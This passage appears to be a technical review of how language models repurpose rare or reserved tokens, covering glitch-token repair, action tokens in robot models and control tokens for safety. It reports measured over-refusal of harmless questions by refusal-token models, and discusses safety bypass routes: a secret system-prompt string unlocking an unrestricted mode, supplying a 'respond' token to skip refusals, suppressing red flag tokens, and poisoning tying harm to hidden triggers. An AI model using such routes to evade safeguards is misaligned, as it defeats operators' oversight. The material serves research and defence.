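Even reserved tokens, which have no ordinary use, may have learned associations. Land and Bartolo expected tokens such as the mask marker, which stands for a hidden word in some older training methods, to be completely untrained, but in many models the tokens' vectors showed signs of training. This is probably because code and guides about language models contain the marker as text, which the tokenizer converted into the reserved token. If so, a developer who later gives the token a new purpose would be replacing unintended associations from the original training.

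Jamba, a model from AI21, has 1,542 untrained special tokens. Only one other special token, which marks the start of a text, was trained. Its vectors clearly show that the model saw it in training, but the repetition test alone would class it as severely under-trained. Its probability in the test never rose above about one in a hundred million, because the model reads this token but never needs to write it. A token that a developer overloads as an input signal could likewise work perfectly after fine-tuning and still fail the test, so an auditor would have to examine its input vector or test whether the signal works.

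Under-trained text tokens can also cause a model to emit control tokens. Land and Bartolo asked Mistral's "large" model, whose weights were not public, to copy strings that are typically under-trained in Mistral's open models. It occasionally answered with special tokens, including the marker for tool calls and a numbered control token. Mistral later released a tokenizer that contained both. The output vectors of unused tokens point in a similar direction, so trying to copy one of these tokens may also have raised the scores of reserved tokens. But Land and Bartolo did not report how often the control tokens appeared and could not inspect the model's vectors to confirm the cause. In GPT-4o, they found an under-trained text token that appears to make the model produce its end-of-text token.

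StarCoder2's tokenizer can turn ordinary input into a control token. Its vocabulary lacks a token for one of the byte values that can occur in text, so the tokenizer replaces that byte with its unknown-input token, which is also the end-of-text token. The byte is rare because it belongs to characters that Unicode has not yet assigned, but Land and Bartolo note that such characters do occur on web pages. A filter that searches the input for the written end-of-text marker would miss these cases, because the marker appears only after tokenization.

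Configuration errors can have the opposite effect and make a token impossible to trigger. The tokenizers of Gemma and Yi had special tokens for HTML tags, but an earlier processing step split the tags before the tokenizer could match them. Google's Gemma team fixed this after Land and Bartolo reported it. Cohere's Command R models had more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that no text could produce. If a developer inserts a control token's ID directly during training but relies on the tokenizer to produce it in use, the model could receive the pieces of the marker instead of the token it was trained on.

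### Repairing tokens by changing their vectors

All these findings describe tokens before they are given new meanings. They can help an auditor pick out a token with little meaning to lose, but they don't show how giving that token a new meaning will affect the rest of the model. Attempts to repair glitch tokens come closer to showing this, because the researchers change particular tokens and then test the others.

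*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that glitch tokens can lead models to produce unsafe output despite their safety training. The paper's repair method, GlitchEdit, changes the tokens' vectors without further training. It reduced the average rate of unsafe output from 96.36% to 2.87%, and the paper reports that the models' overall performance held up.

In the GlitchPatch experiments, GlitchEdit mixed each glitch token's vector with those of up to ten nearby normal tokens, and kept the change only if the model then handled the token better. It repaired an average of 58.39% of glitch tokens across the ten models. In a separate safety test on three models, unsafe output fell from 23.4% to 8.8%. The starting rate was much lower than in the first study, so the two tests cannot have been equally demanding, and the reductions are not directly comparable.

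The side effects were small. Of nearly 1.6 million tokens that the ten models had handled correctly, 182 failed after the edits, or about 0.01%. GlitchEdit and two other methods that intervene inside the model lowered the average score on general benchmarks in knowledge, science, mathematics and programming by 0.04 to 0.18 percentage points. Tang and colleagues also asked three models questions about the ordinary words next to a repaired token. With GlitchEdit, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 89.1%, a net loss of five correct answers in 1,500.

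This result is encouraging for overloading because it suggests that a developer can change the vectors of thousands of tokens, with the layers frozen, and barely disturb the rest of the model. The evidence is limited, though, because GlitchEdit moves each vector towards those of normal tokens, which the model can already process. A control token needs a vector that makes the model do something unusual, and often an output vector that lets the model produce the token at the right moment. Tang and colleagues point out that editing the vector in a tied model can also affect the output, which is where leakage would begin.

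GlitchPatch changes the tokens a model receives without changing the model. For each glitch token, it searches for sequences of other tokens that spell the same string and substitutes the one that works best. The method repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens and lowered the loss over the 32 tokens following a repaired token by 4.4%. Fine-tuning can change which sequence works best, so the developer has to repeat the search afterwards. The search took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors.

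Splitting tokens that the model knows well can do harm. Before developing GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues tried deleting the tokenizer's rules for forming glitch tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B this repaired 36.8% of them, but 9.7% of the normal tokens began to fail, and the total number of failures went up. Deleting a fragment can also prevent the tokenizer from forming a common word that contains it. In Qwen3.8-27B, removing "rastructure" split "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model no longer passed the tests on it. Langlais and colleagues avoided this damage when they overwrote the last 19 tokens of their vocabulary, because no earlier token could have been built from them.

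## Fine-tuning experiments that overwrite rarely used tokens

Some developers have overwritten rarely used tokens with new meanings instead of repairing them. They have done this in small models that answer questions from documents and in models that control robots. Most of the evidence about how overwriting affects unrelated abilities comes from the robot models.

### Pleias-RAG's recycled tokens

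Langlais and colleagues recycled 19 text tokens instead of using reserved ones for their two document-answering models, Pleias-RAG-350m and Pleias-RAG-1B. These tokens had received little training because the tokenizer was built from a representative sample of the training data, so strings that were rare in the sample were also rare in the full data.

The strings that lost their single tokens include "catching", the number 737, a Greek verb root, the fragment "influenc" and the French word "magnifique". Some of these are everyday words. If the old strings had stayed in the tokenizer, a user who typed "magnifique" could have triggered a control token.

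Training used about 3.1 million examples, or 9.5 billion tokens. Langlais and colleagues think that learning the new tokens probably explains much of the steep early drop in loss. They report that the old meanings disappeared during the same period. But a falling loss only shows that a model has learned where the control tokens belong. It is weak evidence about what happened to the old meanings, because no training text could still express them through those IDs.

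Langlais and colleagues describe the recycling without reporting any test on sentences with "catching" or "magnifique", or any count of control tokens in the wrong places. They also don't compare the models with others trained on the same data with new or reserved tokens. The finished models beat others with fewer than 4 billion parameters on two standard tests of answering from documents, and performed consistently across the main European languages. Serious damage to performance on their own task is therefore unlikely, but these tests use the control tokens as intended and would miss most side effects elsewhere. Langlais and colleagues write that such intensive specialisation makes a model less flexible, but they attribute this to the amount of narrow training, which would presumably have a similar effect whichever tokens served as markers.

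### How robot models turn movements into tokens

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. Developers can use one to control a robot by expressing each movement as a series of tokens. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that later models copied. Each command to the robot arm has eight parts: three for the change in position, three for rotation, one for the gripper, and one for ending the task. The method divides the range of each continuous part into 256 equal bins, so a command becomes eight whole numbers.

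RT-2 fine-tunes two existing vision-language models to output robot actions as tokens, dividing the range of each continuous action dimension into 256 bins. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so RT-2 uses the token for 128 to represent bin 128. PaLM-E had no such set, so RT-2 overwrites its 256 least frequently used tokens to represent the bins.

Both methods are overloading, but the PaLI-X version reuses tokens that are in common use. The token for 128 represents a number in an answer about a photo and a movement in a robot command, and the model can only distinguish the two from context. Brohan and colleagues trained on robot recordings together with the models' original web data, so the examples could include number tokens in both uses, but they mixed the data because it helped the robots cope with new situations.

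They also restricted the output. During robot tasks, the software let the model choose only from V, the set of valid action tokens, which changes the probability of each one to

p_V(i) = p(i) / Σ_{j in V} p(j)

If the model gives 60% of the probability to action tokens and 40% to ordinary words, restricting the output to action tokens removes the words and scales up the rest, so the robot still gets a valid command. The robot's success rate therefore can't be used to detect that the model partly missed the signal. The restriction doesn't apply to ordinary questions about images, so it can't stop action tokens from leaking into those answers. In the PaLI-X version, a leaked action token would look like a plain number.

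*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open robot model with 7 billion parameters, built on Llama 2 and trained on about 970,000 recordings of robot tasks. Llama's tokenizer reserves only 100 places for new tokens, too few for the 256 bins used to represent movements, so the developers overwrote the last 256 tokens, which they describe as the least used. They also changed the bins to cover only the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded movements, because a few extreme movements would otherwise widen every bin and make the commands less precise.

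According to PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer*, which reproduces the conversion, each part of a movement becomes a number between −1 and 1, and then a bin number. The token ID is the vocabulary size, 32,000, minus the bin number. A full movement in the negative direction becomes 31,999, no movement becomes 31,872, and a full movement in the positive direction becomes 31,744.

*Unveiling the Potential of Vision-Language-Action Models with Open-Ended Multimodal Instructions* (2025) uses the same approach with the least frequent tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. *FAST* (2025) instead replaces simple bins with a compressed code that performs better, particularly for robots that need many commands per second. FAST rewrites a short series of movements as a sum of waves, then uses byte-pair encoding to merge frequent patterns (*SCALE*, 2026). The robot model π0-FAST draws all its action tokens from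 a set of 2,048 such codes.

MiniVLA, a smaller version of OpenVLA from the Stanford AI Lab, can add new tokens instead of overwriting old ones. The published results don't allow a useful comparison of the two options because they don't separate the choice of token from changes in how movements are encoded. MiniVLA completed 61.4% of a set of simulated tasks with simple bins, 62.4% with a learned code for single movements, and 77% with a learned code for several movements at once. The question-answering scores come from the model before robot training, so they can't show side effects.

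### Ordinary text that still maps to action tokens

OpenVLA appears to have kept the old strings in its tokenizer, whereas Langlais and colleagues removed them from theirs. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes the model as using Llama 2's tokenizer for instructions and overwriting the 256 least used tokens with actions. A tokenizer configuration that a user posted on Hugging Face for a fine-tuned OpenVLA specifies the standard Llama tokenizer and lists only four special tokens (IDs 0, 1, 2 and 32,000), none of which is an action token.

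The overwriting therefore seems to affect only the model's weights and the software that turns IDs into movements. Any text that Llama 2 encodes with an ID between 31,744 and 31,999 would still get that ID in an instruction to the robot. The configuration comes from a user's copy rather than the original release, but the arithmetic in the PyTorch documentation also requires no change to the tokenizer.

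Such a collision could distort the instruction, but it wouldn't move the robot directly, because the software converts only the model's output into movements. OpenVLA writes a movement command one token at a time and reads its earlier action tokens before writing the next, so training also changes those tokens' input vectors. If an instruction contained an old word or character with one of these IDs, the model would receive it as a movement code in the middle of a sentence.

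Software that reads a model's output can also mistake ordinary text for control tokens. MolmoAct is a robot model whose output can contain both text and movements. A copy of its code on GitCode uses rules of thumb to find the action tokens. It skips lists that contain only numbers, since these may be coordinates, and can require at least one character outside the basic Latin set, which helps to exclude plain words. An ordinary list of the expected length could pass both checks if it included an accented or Chinese word, and the software would then read it as a movement.

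### The same digits as text and as unused tokens

Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest controlled test in *Actions as Language*. They wanted to train a robot model without losing the original model's knowledge. They used Google's Gemini to rewrite robot recordings as text, where each step has a short task such as "Grasp Lid Handle", a plan in words, and a list of numbers for the movements. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B on this text with LoRA, in one pass through the data.

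For comparison, they trained a second version with the same data and method, but replaced the digits 0 to 9 with ten unused tokens to which Gemma assigned the lowest probabilities. For example, a movement of 0.023 became four unused tokens and an ordinary decimal point. The tasks, plans, brackets and minus signs stayed as text. They then tested both versions and the original Gemma on twelve image question-answering benchmarks, including these seven.

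| Test | Original Gemma | Digits as unused tokens | Digits as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college subjects) | 46.0 | 45.9 | 42.7 |
| MMStar (general visual reasoning) | 46.3 | 45.2 | 48.0 |
| OCRBench (text in images) | 75.0 | 65.5 | 63.9 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 80.6 | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 78.5 | 74.1 | 74.0 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 55.1 | 41.8 | 58.3 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 50.6 | 44.5 | 43.3 |

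Both fine-tuned versions lost some ability. The text version scored higher on seven of the twelve tests and the unused-token version on five. Averaged over ten tests, excluding ChartQA and MME, which uses a different scale, the original model scored 64.8 and the fine-tuned versions both scored about 59.7, within 0.1 points of each other. The loss of about five points therefore seems to come from the robot training, since it hardly depended on which tokens represented the digits.

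This is somewhat surprising given the gradients. Before fine-tuning, Gemma gave the movements a much lower probability when unused tokens replaced the digits, so training needed stronger gradients to make them likely. The stronger gradients caused no measurable loss on most of these tests. Hancock and colleagues conclude that LoRA is mainly responsible for preserving the model's knowledge.

ChartQA is the main exception. The unused-token version lost 13.3 points, while the text version gained 3.2. MME scores followed a similar pattern, falling from 1,182 to 1,082 with unused tokens and rising to 1,392 with text. Output leakage could explain the result on charts, where many answers are numbers. The unused-token version had learned to write placeholders in place of digits, and might have done the same when it read a value off a chart. But documents and other images also contain many numbers,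 and the gaps there were much smaller. The text version may instead have benefited from practice with numbers. Counting the placeholders in the wrong answers would show whether leakage occurred.

The choice of token made a bigger difference to the robot. Both versions handled simple, familiar tasks fairly well, but the text version did better on every task. In the hardest one, the robot had to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a Pokémon character who did not appear in the robot data. The version with unused tokens succeeded in 9 of 30 trials (30%), and the text version in 18 of 30 (60%). If the two were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 25.

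The text version also scored higher when Hancock and colleagues rated the written plans. The unused-token version struggled with instructions in Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi, even though both versions wrote their plans in ordinary words before any movement. So the choice of token may have affected ordinary text too, at least in answers to robot prompts. Hancock and colleagues suggest that the unused-token version kept its general knowledge but had trouble connecting it to the action tokens.

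The LoRA setup may also be a cause. It lists the attention and feed-forward layers for training, but not the token vectors. If those vectors stayed fixed, the model could distinguish the placeholders only by the small differences they already had. The difference between two tokens' scores is (u_i − u_j) · h, which is close to zero when u_i and u_j are nearly the same. Since training pushes unused tokens in a similar direction, the model may have had trouble choosing the placeholder for 3 over the one for 7, or reading its earlier digits correctly. Training the ten vectors as well might have narrowed the gap in robot performance.

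The experiment also can't show whether overwriting destroys an old meaning, because Gemma's placeholders had no ordinary use. Users couldn't trigger them by typing common words, either.

### Losses in models with and without action tokens

OpenVLA lost far more. Hancock and colleagues gave the same twelve tests to OpenVLA and to Prismatic, the vision-language model that OpenVLA's developers fine-tuned to make it. Prismatic scored 38.8 on MMStar, 42.5 on a test of reading text in photos, and 16.7 on ChartQA. OpenVLA scored 0 on all three and on seven of the other tests. Its score on MMMU fell to 26.3, from Prismatic's 35.0, which is close to what guessing would give.

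OpenVLA's zeros probably reflect more than lost knowledge. MMStar questions have four options, so a model that guessed would score about 25. A score of 0 suggests that OpenVLA didn't produce usable answers. That would be an extreme form of output leakage, and it fits how the model was trained. The loss covered only action tokens, so ordinary words were never the correct output and every training step pushed their logits down. OpenVLA also scored 43.0 on the Chinese version of a test where it scored 0 in English, which is hard to explain by forgetting alone.

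A tester could separate the two effects by reversing RT-2's restriction, so that the software allows OpenVLA to output only the answer letters. If OpenVLA then chose the right ones, the knowledge would still be there and leakage would be the main problem. If it chose no better than chance, the layers would have lost the knowledge or the ability to use it.

Training on text doesn't necessarily prevent the loss. ECoT, a variant of OpenVLA, writes out its reasoning before each movement, so its training included ordinary text. It still scored at or near zero on nine of the twelve tests and 4.1 on another. However, the reasoning was always about robot tasks, so training on it may not have preserved the model's ability to answer other questions.

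*Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compares two robot models that started from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma. π0-FAST outputs movements as tokens, while π0.5 produces continuous movements through a separate part of the model. On VQAv2, a test with questions about photos, PaliGemma scored 53.8, π0-FAST 9.9 and π0.5 8.2.

The model with continuous movements therefore lost slightly more, even though its training also included language tasks. This suggests that robot training can destroy a model's ability to answer questions even when the finished model doesn't use tokens for movements. On a photo description test, π0.5 scored higher than π0-FAST (9.4 against 1.2), but both were far below PaliGemma's 33.6.

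More direct evidence for weight drift comes from what happened when Aissi and colleagues partly reversed the weight changes. They subtracted PaliGemma's weights from those of the robot model to get the total change, Δ, and then added back only a fraction α of it:

θ_merged = θ_PaliGemma + α Δ

α = 0 gives PaliGemma, and α = 1 gives the robot model. The next table shows the results for π0-FAST, with robot success averaged over three groups of simulated tasks.

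| Share of the change kept (α) | VQAv2 score | Robot success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (PaliGemma) | 53.8 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 32.4 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 21.7 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 15.3 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 12% |
| 1 (π0-FAST) | 9.9 | 80% |

Question answering recovered steadily as the change got smaller, without any further training. This shows that the damage lies in weights that the two models share. It doesn't prove that π0-FAST retained the knowledge, because mixing in the old weights could have restored some of it even if fine-tuning had erased it. The calculation may also include the action tokens' vectors, because π0-FAST uses the same output layer for words and movements, so part of the recovery could come from less leakage.

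The robot's skills disappeared much faster than the language ability returned. To keep both, Aissi and colleagues split each layer's change into separate directions, then used robot recordings and PaliGemma's own descriptions of the scenes to learn how much of each direction to keep. For π0.5, the VQAv2 score rose to 48.7, while average robot success fell only from 91% to 90%. For π0-FAST, the score rose to 28.9, and robot success fell from 80% to 71%.

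They suggest that π0-FAST recovered less because words and movements share an output layer. If so, action tokens do cause some harm in addition to the harm from drift. The recovery also depended on new training towards PaliGemma's behaviour, so these figures are weaker evidence of what caused the damage than the simple mixing results in the table.

### Why drift is the likelier cause

How developers train the shared weights seems to matter more than which tokens they choose. Gemma kept most of its abilities when trained with LoRA, whether it wrote digits or unused tokens. Robot models trained with other methods lost most of theirs, even when they produced continuous movements instead of tokens. The GlitchPatch experiments are also consistent with this, since changing thousands of token vectors did little harm while the layers stayed frozen.

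The comparison between Gemma and OpenVLA can't show which part of the training made the difference, because the two differ in almost every respect.

| | Gemma with unused tokens | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12 billion | 7 billion |
| Overloaded tokens | 10 placeholders | 256 tokens from the ordinary vocabulary |
| Training method | LoRA | Full fine-tuning, including the part that reads images |
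| Passes through the data | 1 | 27 |
| What the model learned to write | Tasks and plans in words, then movements | Movements only |

The number of passes through the training data could matter as much as LoRA. The OpenVLA paper reports that the robot kept improving until the model predicted more than 95% of action tokens correctly, which took far more passes than language models usually get. The robot also performed much worse when the vision encoder was frozen, so the encoder was trained too, although earlier work had found that vision-language models usually do better with it frozen. Training the encoder could harm question answering even if the language layers stayed the same.

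The comparison between the two PaliGemma models is also imperfect, because they differ in their training data as well as in how they produce movements, and π0.5 may have learned from action tokens at an earlier stage. Aissi and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and only on simulated robot tasks. In Hancock and colleagues' tests, π0.5 also did poorly on most questions, but it normally takes input from several cameras, and they had to mask the missing views.

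To isolate the effect of the tokens, a developer could train four versions of one model on the same data, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning and representing digits either as text or as unused tokens. Hancock and colleagues trained only the two LoRA versions. If full fine-tuning caused large losses even with digits as text, the tokens could not be responsible for those losses. Two more versions that overwrite ordinary words would show whether a token's existing meaning matters, provided the tests include sentences with those words.

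## Fine-tuning experiments that use tokens as safety signals

Developers have overloaded tokens to represent movements in robot models, and they have also used control tokens to make language models safer. Some put a signal in the input to set how cautious the model should be. Others train the model to write a signal itself, for example when it refuses a request or gives an uncertain answer. Anyone who can put an input signal in the right part of the prompt can trigger it, so developers have to keep it from users. When the model writes the signal, its predictions determine when the signal appears, so any user whose question resembles the training examples may trigger it without knowing that it exists.

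### A mode switch in the system prompt

Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, trained Qwen3-8B to give a safe and constructive answer, refuse, or answer without safety restrictions, depending on which random string is in the system prompt. The developers wanted the unrestricted mode for internal testing. These "magic tokens" are strings of ordinary characters with no reserved ID, so this is overloading, although a random string has little earlier meaning to lose and users are very unlikely to type one by accident.

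Si and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write all three kinds of answer to each of about 11,000 English and 16,500 Chinese prompts. Each prompt appeared in the training data three times, with a different string and kind of answer each time, so the model could predict the right kind of answer only by using the string. They added about 60,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned the model with the standard loss.

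Each response to a safety test scored 0 points if it was unsafe, 1 if it was a refusal, and 2 if it was safe and constructive. The table shows the results as a percentage of the maximum score. The jailbreak column shows results for one of the five English tests, which uses prompts designed to get around safety training.

| Model and system prompt | English average | English jailbreaks | Chinese average |
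|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 78.3 | 69.1 | 73.7 |
| Fine-tuned, string for safe answers | 97.5 | 94.3 | 95.1 |
| Fine-tuned, random string | 90.8 | 83.4 | 88.3 |
| Fine-tuned, no system prompt | 94.0 | 87.4 | 91.5 |

In a version trained only on English, the string for safe answers produced an unsafe one in 0.6% of cases. The refusal string worked 89% of the time, but it also made the model refuse harmless questions. On a test set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, the model refused 84% of the total. Even if it refused every unsafe prompt, it also refused at least 70% of the safe ones. Si and colleagues suggest that a moderation filter could select this mode for risky prompts. If the filter flagged a harmless question by mistake, the model would usually refuse to answer it.

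Si and colleagues tested helpfulness only on safety test sets, so the effect on general abilities such as mathematics and programming is unknown. On those sets, the helpfulness score fell from 0.50 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the share of safe responses rose from 71% to 97%. The score ignores ethics, so it drops whenever the model declines a harmful request, even if its abilities haven't changed.

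The design relies on keeping the string secret. The server adds it to the system prompt, where users can't see it. The tests with a random string and with no system prompt show what happens when someone doesn't know the string, but they don't measure how hard it would be to discover. Si and colleagues withheld the three-mode model because of its unrestricted mode and released a version without that mode, which is a stronger protection than a secret string.

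### How models learn to write a signal

*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on answers that each began with a "refuse" or "respond" token. Since this token comes first, the probability of "refuse" indicates how likely the model is to refuse. A developer can set a threshold for this probability to make the model refuse more or less often without retraining it.

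Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a new token for missing knowledge and trained several models further on ordinary text. Whenever a model's most likely next token was wrong, part of the training target moved from the correct token to the new one. The share that moved was

λ = ½ (1 − p(correct) / p(most likely))

Suppose a model completing "Paris is the capital of" gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.15. Then λ is 0.375, so the target is 62.5% "France" and 37.5% "I don't know". If "France" is already the most likely token, λ is zero, and an extra loss term lowers the probability of the "I don't know" token to prevent false alarms.

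Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, instead overloaded an unused reserved token in three small models. They trained each model to produce this red flag token during a harmful answer, using a loss with three parts:

L = a · L_flag + b · D_after + c · D_benign

The loss has three parts. L_flag makes the red flag token more likely at positions up to a random point in a harmful answer. The other two parts measure how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's, one after the red flag and the other, D_benign, in harmless conversations. D_benign therefore penalises leakage and drift directly. Unlike the standard loss on mixed-in ordinary text, it compares the model with its own earlier behaviour.

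The company running the model can read the red flag token's probability at each step and treat anything above a threshold as a warning, even if the token never appears in the answer. Xhonneux and colleagues used thresholds of 0.001 and 0.01, so checking only for the token in the text would miss many warnings.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train a model to write an ordinary string, the word "uncertain" in angle brackets, when its reasoning seemed unreliable. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. If the model has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is 7q − 2 without the marker and 3.5q with it. Writing the marker therefore earns more on average whenever q is below about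 57%, so the reward encourages the model to mark some answers that are correct.

Developers can also introduce a signal before fine-tuning. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters from scratch, inserting a harmfulness tag at random positions in unsafe text. The tags made up 5% of each unsafe passage's length. When the model generates text, a search method called SafeBeam compares several continuations at each step and discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next.

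### False alarms

In Guo and colleagues' comparison of methods on factual questions, their system flagged 88% of wrong answers. About 20% of its flags were false alarms, which affected roughly a quarter of all correct answers. A flag makes the software look up more information, so a false alarm wastes time. The same error rate would be a much bigger problem if a flag blocked the answer.

In older experiments, Jain and colleagues trained models on the same data with and without the refusal token, which helps separate the token's effect from that of the training data. They then counted refusals on 379 questions that a model should answer but that resemble ones it should refuse.

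| Training data | Refusal token | Answerable questions refused | Average on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conversations | No | 1.3% | 61.9 |
| With refusals added | No | 31.8% | 61.5 |
| With refusals added | Yes | 32.9% | 61.0 |
| With refusals and similar answerable questions added | No | 18.2% | 61.6 |
| With refusals and similar answerable questions added | Yes | 13.3% | 62.0 |

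Most of the false refusals came from the refusal examples, since false refusals rose almost as much without the token. Adding answerable questions to the training data reduced them, and using the token then seemed to reduce them slightly more. The further reduction was about 19 questions out of 379, so some of it could be chance.

False refusals also spread to unrelated subjects. When Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse only questions about recent or unclear dates, refusals of general trivia questions rose from almost none to about 15%. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dates to the training data prevented this. The refusal token limited the spread when there was little refusal data, but helped less as the amount grew.

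When models are trained with harmfulness tags, how often they refuse harmless requests depends on whether the software uses the tag to choose their output. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced tags and other safety data at different stages of training. Introducing them early made models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests under ordinary sampling. Under SafeBeam, which uses the tag's probability to select continuations, it made models refuse these requests slightly more often, though the answers they gave were more helpful. SafeBeam discards half the continuations at every step, even when all of them are harmless, so small differences in the tag's probability can affect ordinary answers.

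A developer may also teach the model to raise false alarms by tagging harmless text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of the safety classifier that Maini and colleagues released. Of 975 documents that the classifier rated as severely harmful, 61% were benign, and the audit confirmed only 2.7% as severe. Typical mistakes included chemical safety data sheets and source code. The audit used a different collection of web text, so the error rate in Maini and colleagues' training data may differ. But if the tag often appears in source code, the model will learn to expect it there, and better training won't correct the labels.

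### Lost answers and missing signals

Cohen and colleagues found a clear loss of ability after training with a token that had no earlier meaning. They measured precision (the share of attempted answers that were correct) and recall (the share of all questions answered correctly). For comparison, they also trained Mistral-7B further on ordinary text without the new token.

| Model | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | PopQA precision | PopQA recall |
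|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | 52.0 | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| More training, no new token | 52.2 | 52.2 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| More training with the "I don't know" token | 72.5 | 52.0 | 78.1 | 20.5 |

On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the model with the new token attempted only about a quarter of the questions. It was usually right when it did, but gave about 40% fewer correct answers than before. Additional training without the new token hardly changed recall, so the training alone did not cause this loss. The likely cause is output leakage, in which the "I don't know" token takes probability from correct answers. TriviaQA showed almost no loss, so the damage varied by type of question. Recall collapsed in the two smallest models that Cohen and colleagues tested, which had 70 and 160 million parameters.

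The 2025 red flag models did better. Xhonneux and colleagues report nearly unchanged scores on three standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, which fits the purpose of the D_benign term. But they also used LoRA and did not train a version without the term, so it's unclear how much the term contributed. Sam and colleagues found no clear loss from harmfulness tags either. Models that started safety training at different times averaged 35.6% to 37.2% on general benchmarks, and the one that started earliest scored highest.

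A higher score can also be misleading. In Guo and colleagues' study, average accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses with a final answer in the required format rose from 59% to almost 100%. If only responses in that format could count as correct, accuracy among them fell from about 30% to 28.5%, so much of the gain may come from following the format.

A missing signal doesn't guarantee a safe or correct answer. About 12% of wrong answers in Guo and colleagues' comparison had no flag. Jain and colleagues' model sometimes contradicted its own token, refusing after the "respond" token in 46 of 323 cases and answering after the "refuse" token in 29 of 1,048. Many of those 29 answers were reasonable, such as one stating that the model had no personal opinions and then summarising the scientific consensus. Jain and colleagues also warn that users of a hosted model should not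 have access to the "respond" token, because supplying it might let them bypass a refusal.

The red flag token works only if the company running the model controls the software that checks for it. Someone with the model's weights can ignore the token and use the answer. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that attacks on the model's internal calculations could suppress the token in some models. The defense worked better against people who fine-tune a hosted model to remove its safety training. They had stored the red flag training as a separate LoRA adapter, and reapplying it after the fine-tuning restored much of the protection. Catching more harmful answers still meant more false alarms.

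### Ordinary words that refusals depend on

Even without a special token, refusals may depend on a small part of the vocabulary. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for these tokens by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model. The instruction-tuned model first responded to a set of harmful questions. Both models then read the same responses, and Wang and colleagues calculated for each token v

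d(v) = average of [p_instruct(v) − p_base(v)]

over all positions in the responses. A high value means that safety and instruction training made the token more likely in that setting. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide", "but" and a comma. In Llama 3.1, the token that ends a message is also in the top ten.

To test whether the top 50 tokens affect safety, Wang and colleagues changed the tokens' scores while a model responded to harmful requests. Raising the scores by 5 cut the share of successful attacks from 33.5% to 0.5%, while blocking the tokens raised it to 41.5%. The same changes to random tokens had little effect. However, adding 5 to a token's score multiplies its odds against the unchanged tokens by about 148, which might make the model refuse harmless requests too. Blocking the tokens had a modest effect, since most attacks still failed without them.

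The high starting rate suggests that Wang and colleagues changed the scores in the base model. They name Qwen2.5-7B as the model in this test, and they report a rate of only 3% for the instruction-tuned version on the same benchmark. If they did use the base model, the test shows that these tokens can produce refusals, but not how much the instruction-tuned model relies on them.

As fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered the probability of these tokens, the model became less safe. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues penalized changes in the 50 tokens' probabilities relative to the original model. They tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news articles by topic, with and without harmful examples in the data. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and a safer model complies with fewer of them.

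| Model | News accuracy, no harmful data | HarmBench, no harmful data | News accuracy, 10% harmful data | HarmBench, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 7.0% | 83.2% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.9% | 8.0% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| With the 50 tokens constrained | 88.6% | 6.0% | 89.1% | 13.5% |

When the data contained harmful examples, the constraint preserved most refusals and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Without harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning barely affected refusals, so the constraint had little to prevent, and it lowered accuracy more. The method also took 1.6 times as long and used 1.8 times as much memory in tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

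The choice of tokens explains only part of the improvement. With 10% harmful data, constraining the whole vocabulary gave a HarmBench rate of 73%, and constraining only the 50 tokens lowered it to 69%. Giving more weight to the most important tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from calculating the original model's target probabilities partly without the harmful prompt, because that prompt makes refusal words less likely.

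Developers are unlikely to give "I" or "cannot" a new control meaning, but they could still weaken refusals indirectly. A control token that leaks into the start of an answer takes probability from the words that begin a refusal, and weight drift can lower the scores of those words. Wang and colleagues didn't train a control token, so their results don't show how often this happens, but their list gives developers specific tokens to measure before and after fine-tuning.

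### What normal behaviour elsewhere can establish

According to Si and colleagues' summary of research on data poisoning, training can tie harmful behaviour to a rare signal while the model behaves helpfully in most other situations. Tests without the signal can therefore miss the harmful behaviour. The training may also have changed the model's behaviour in other ways.

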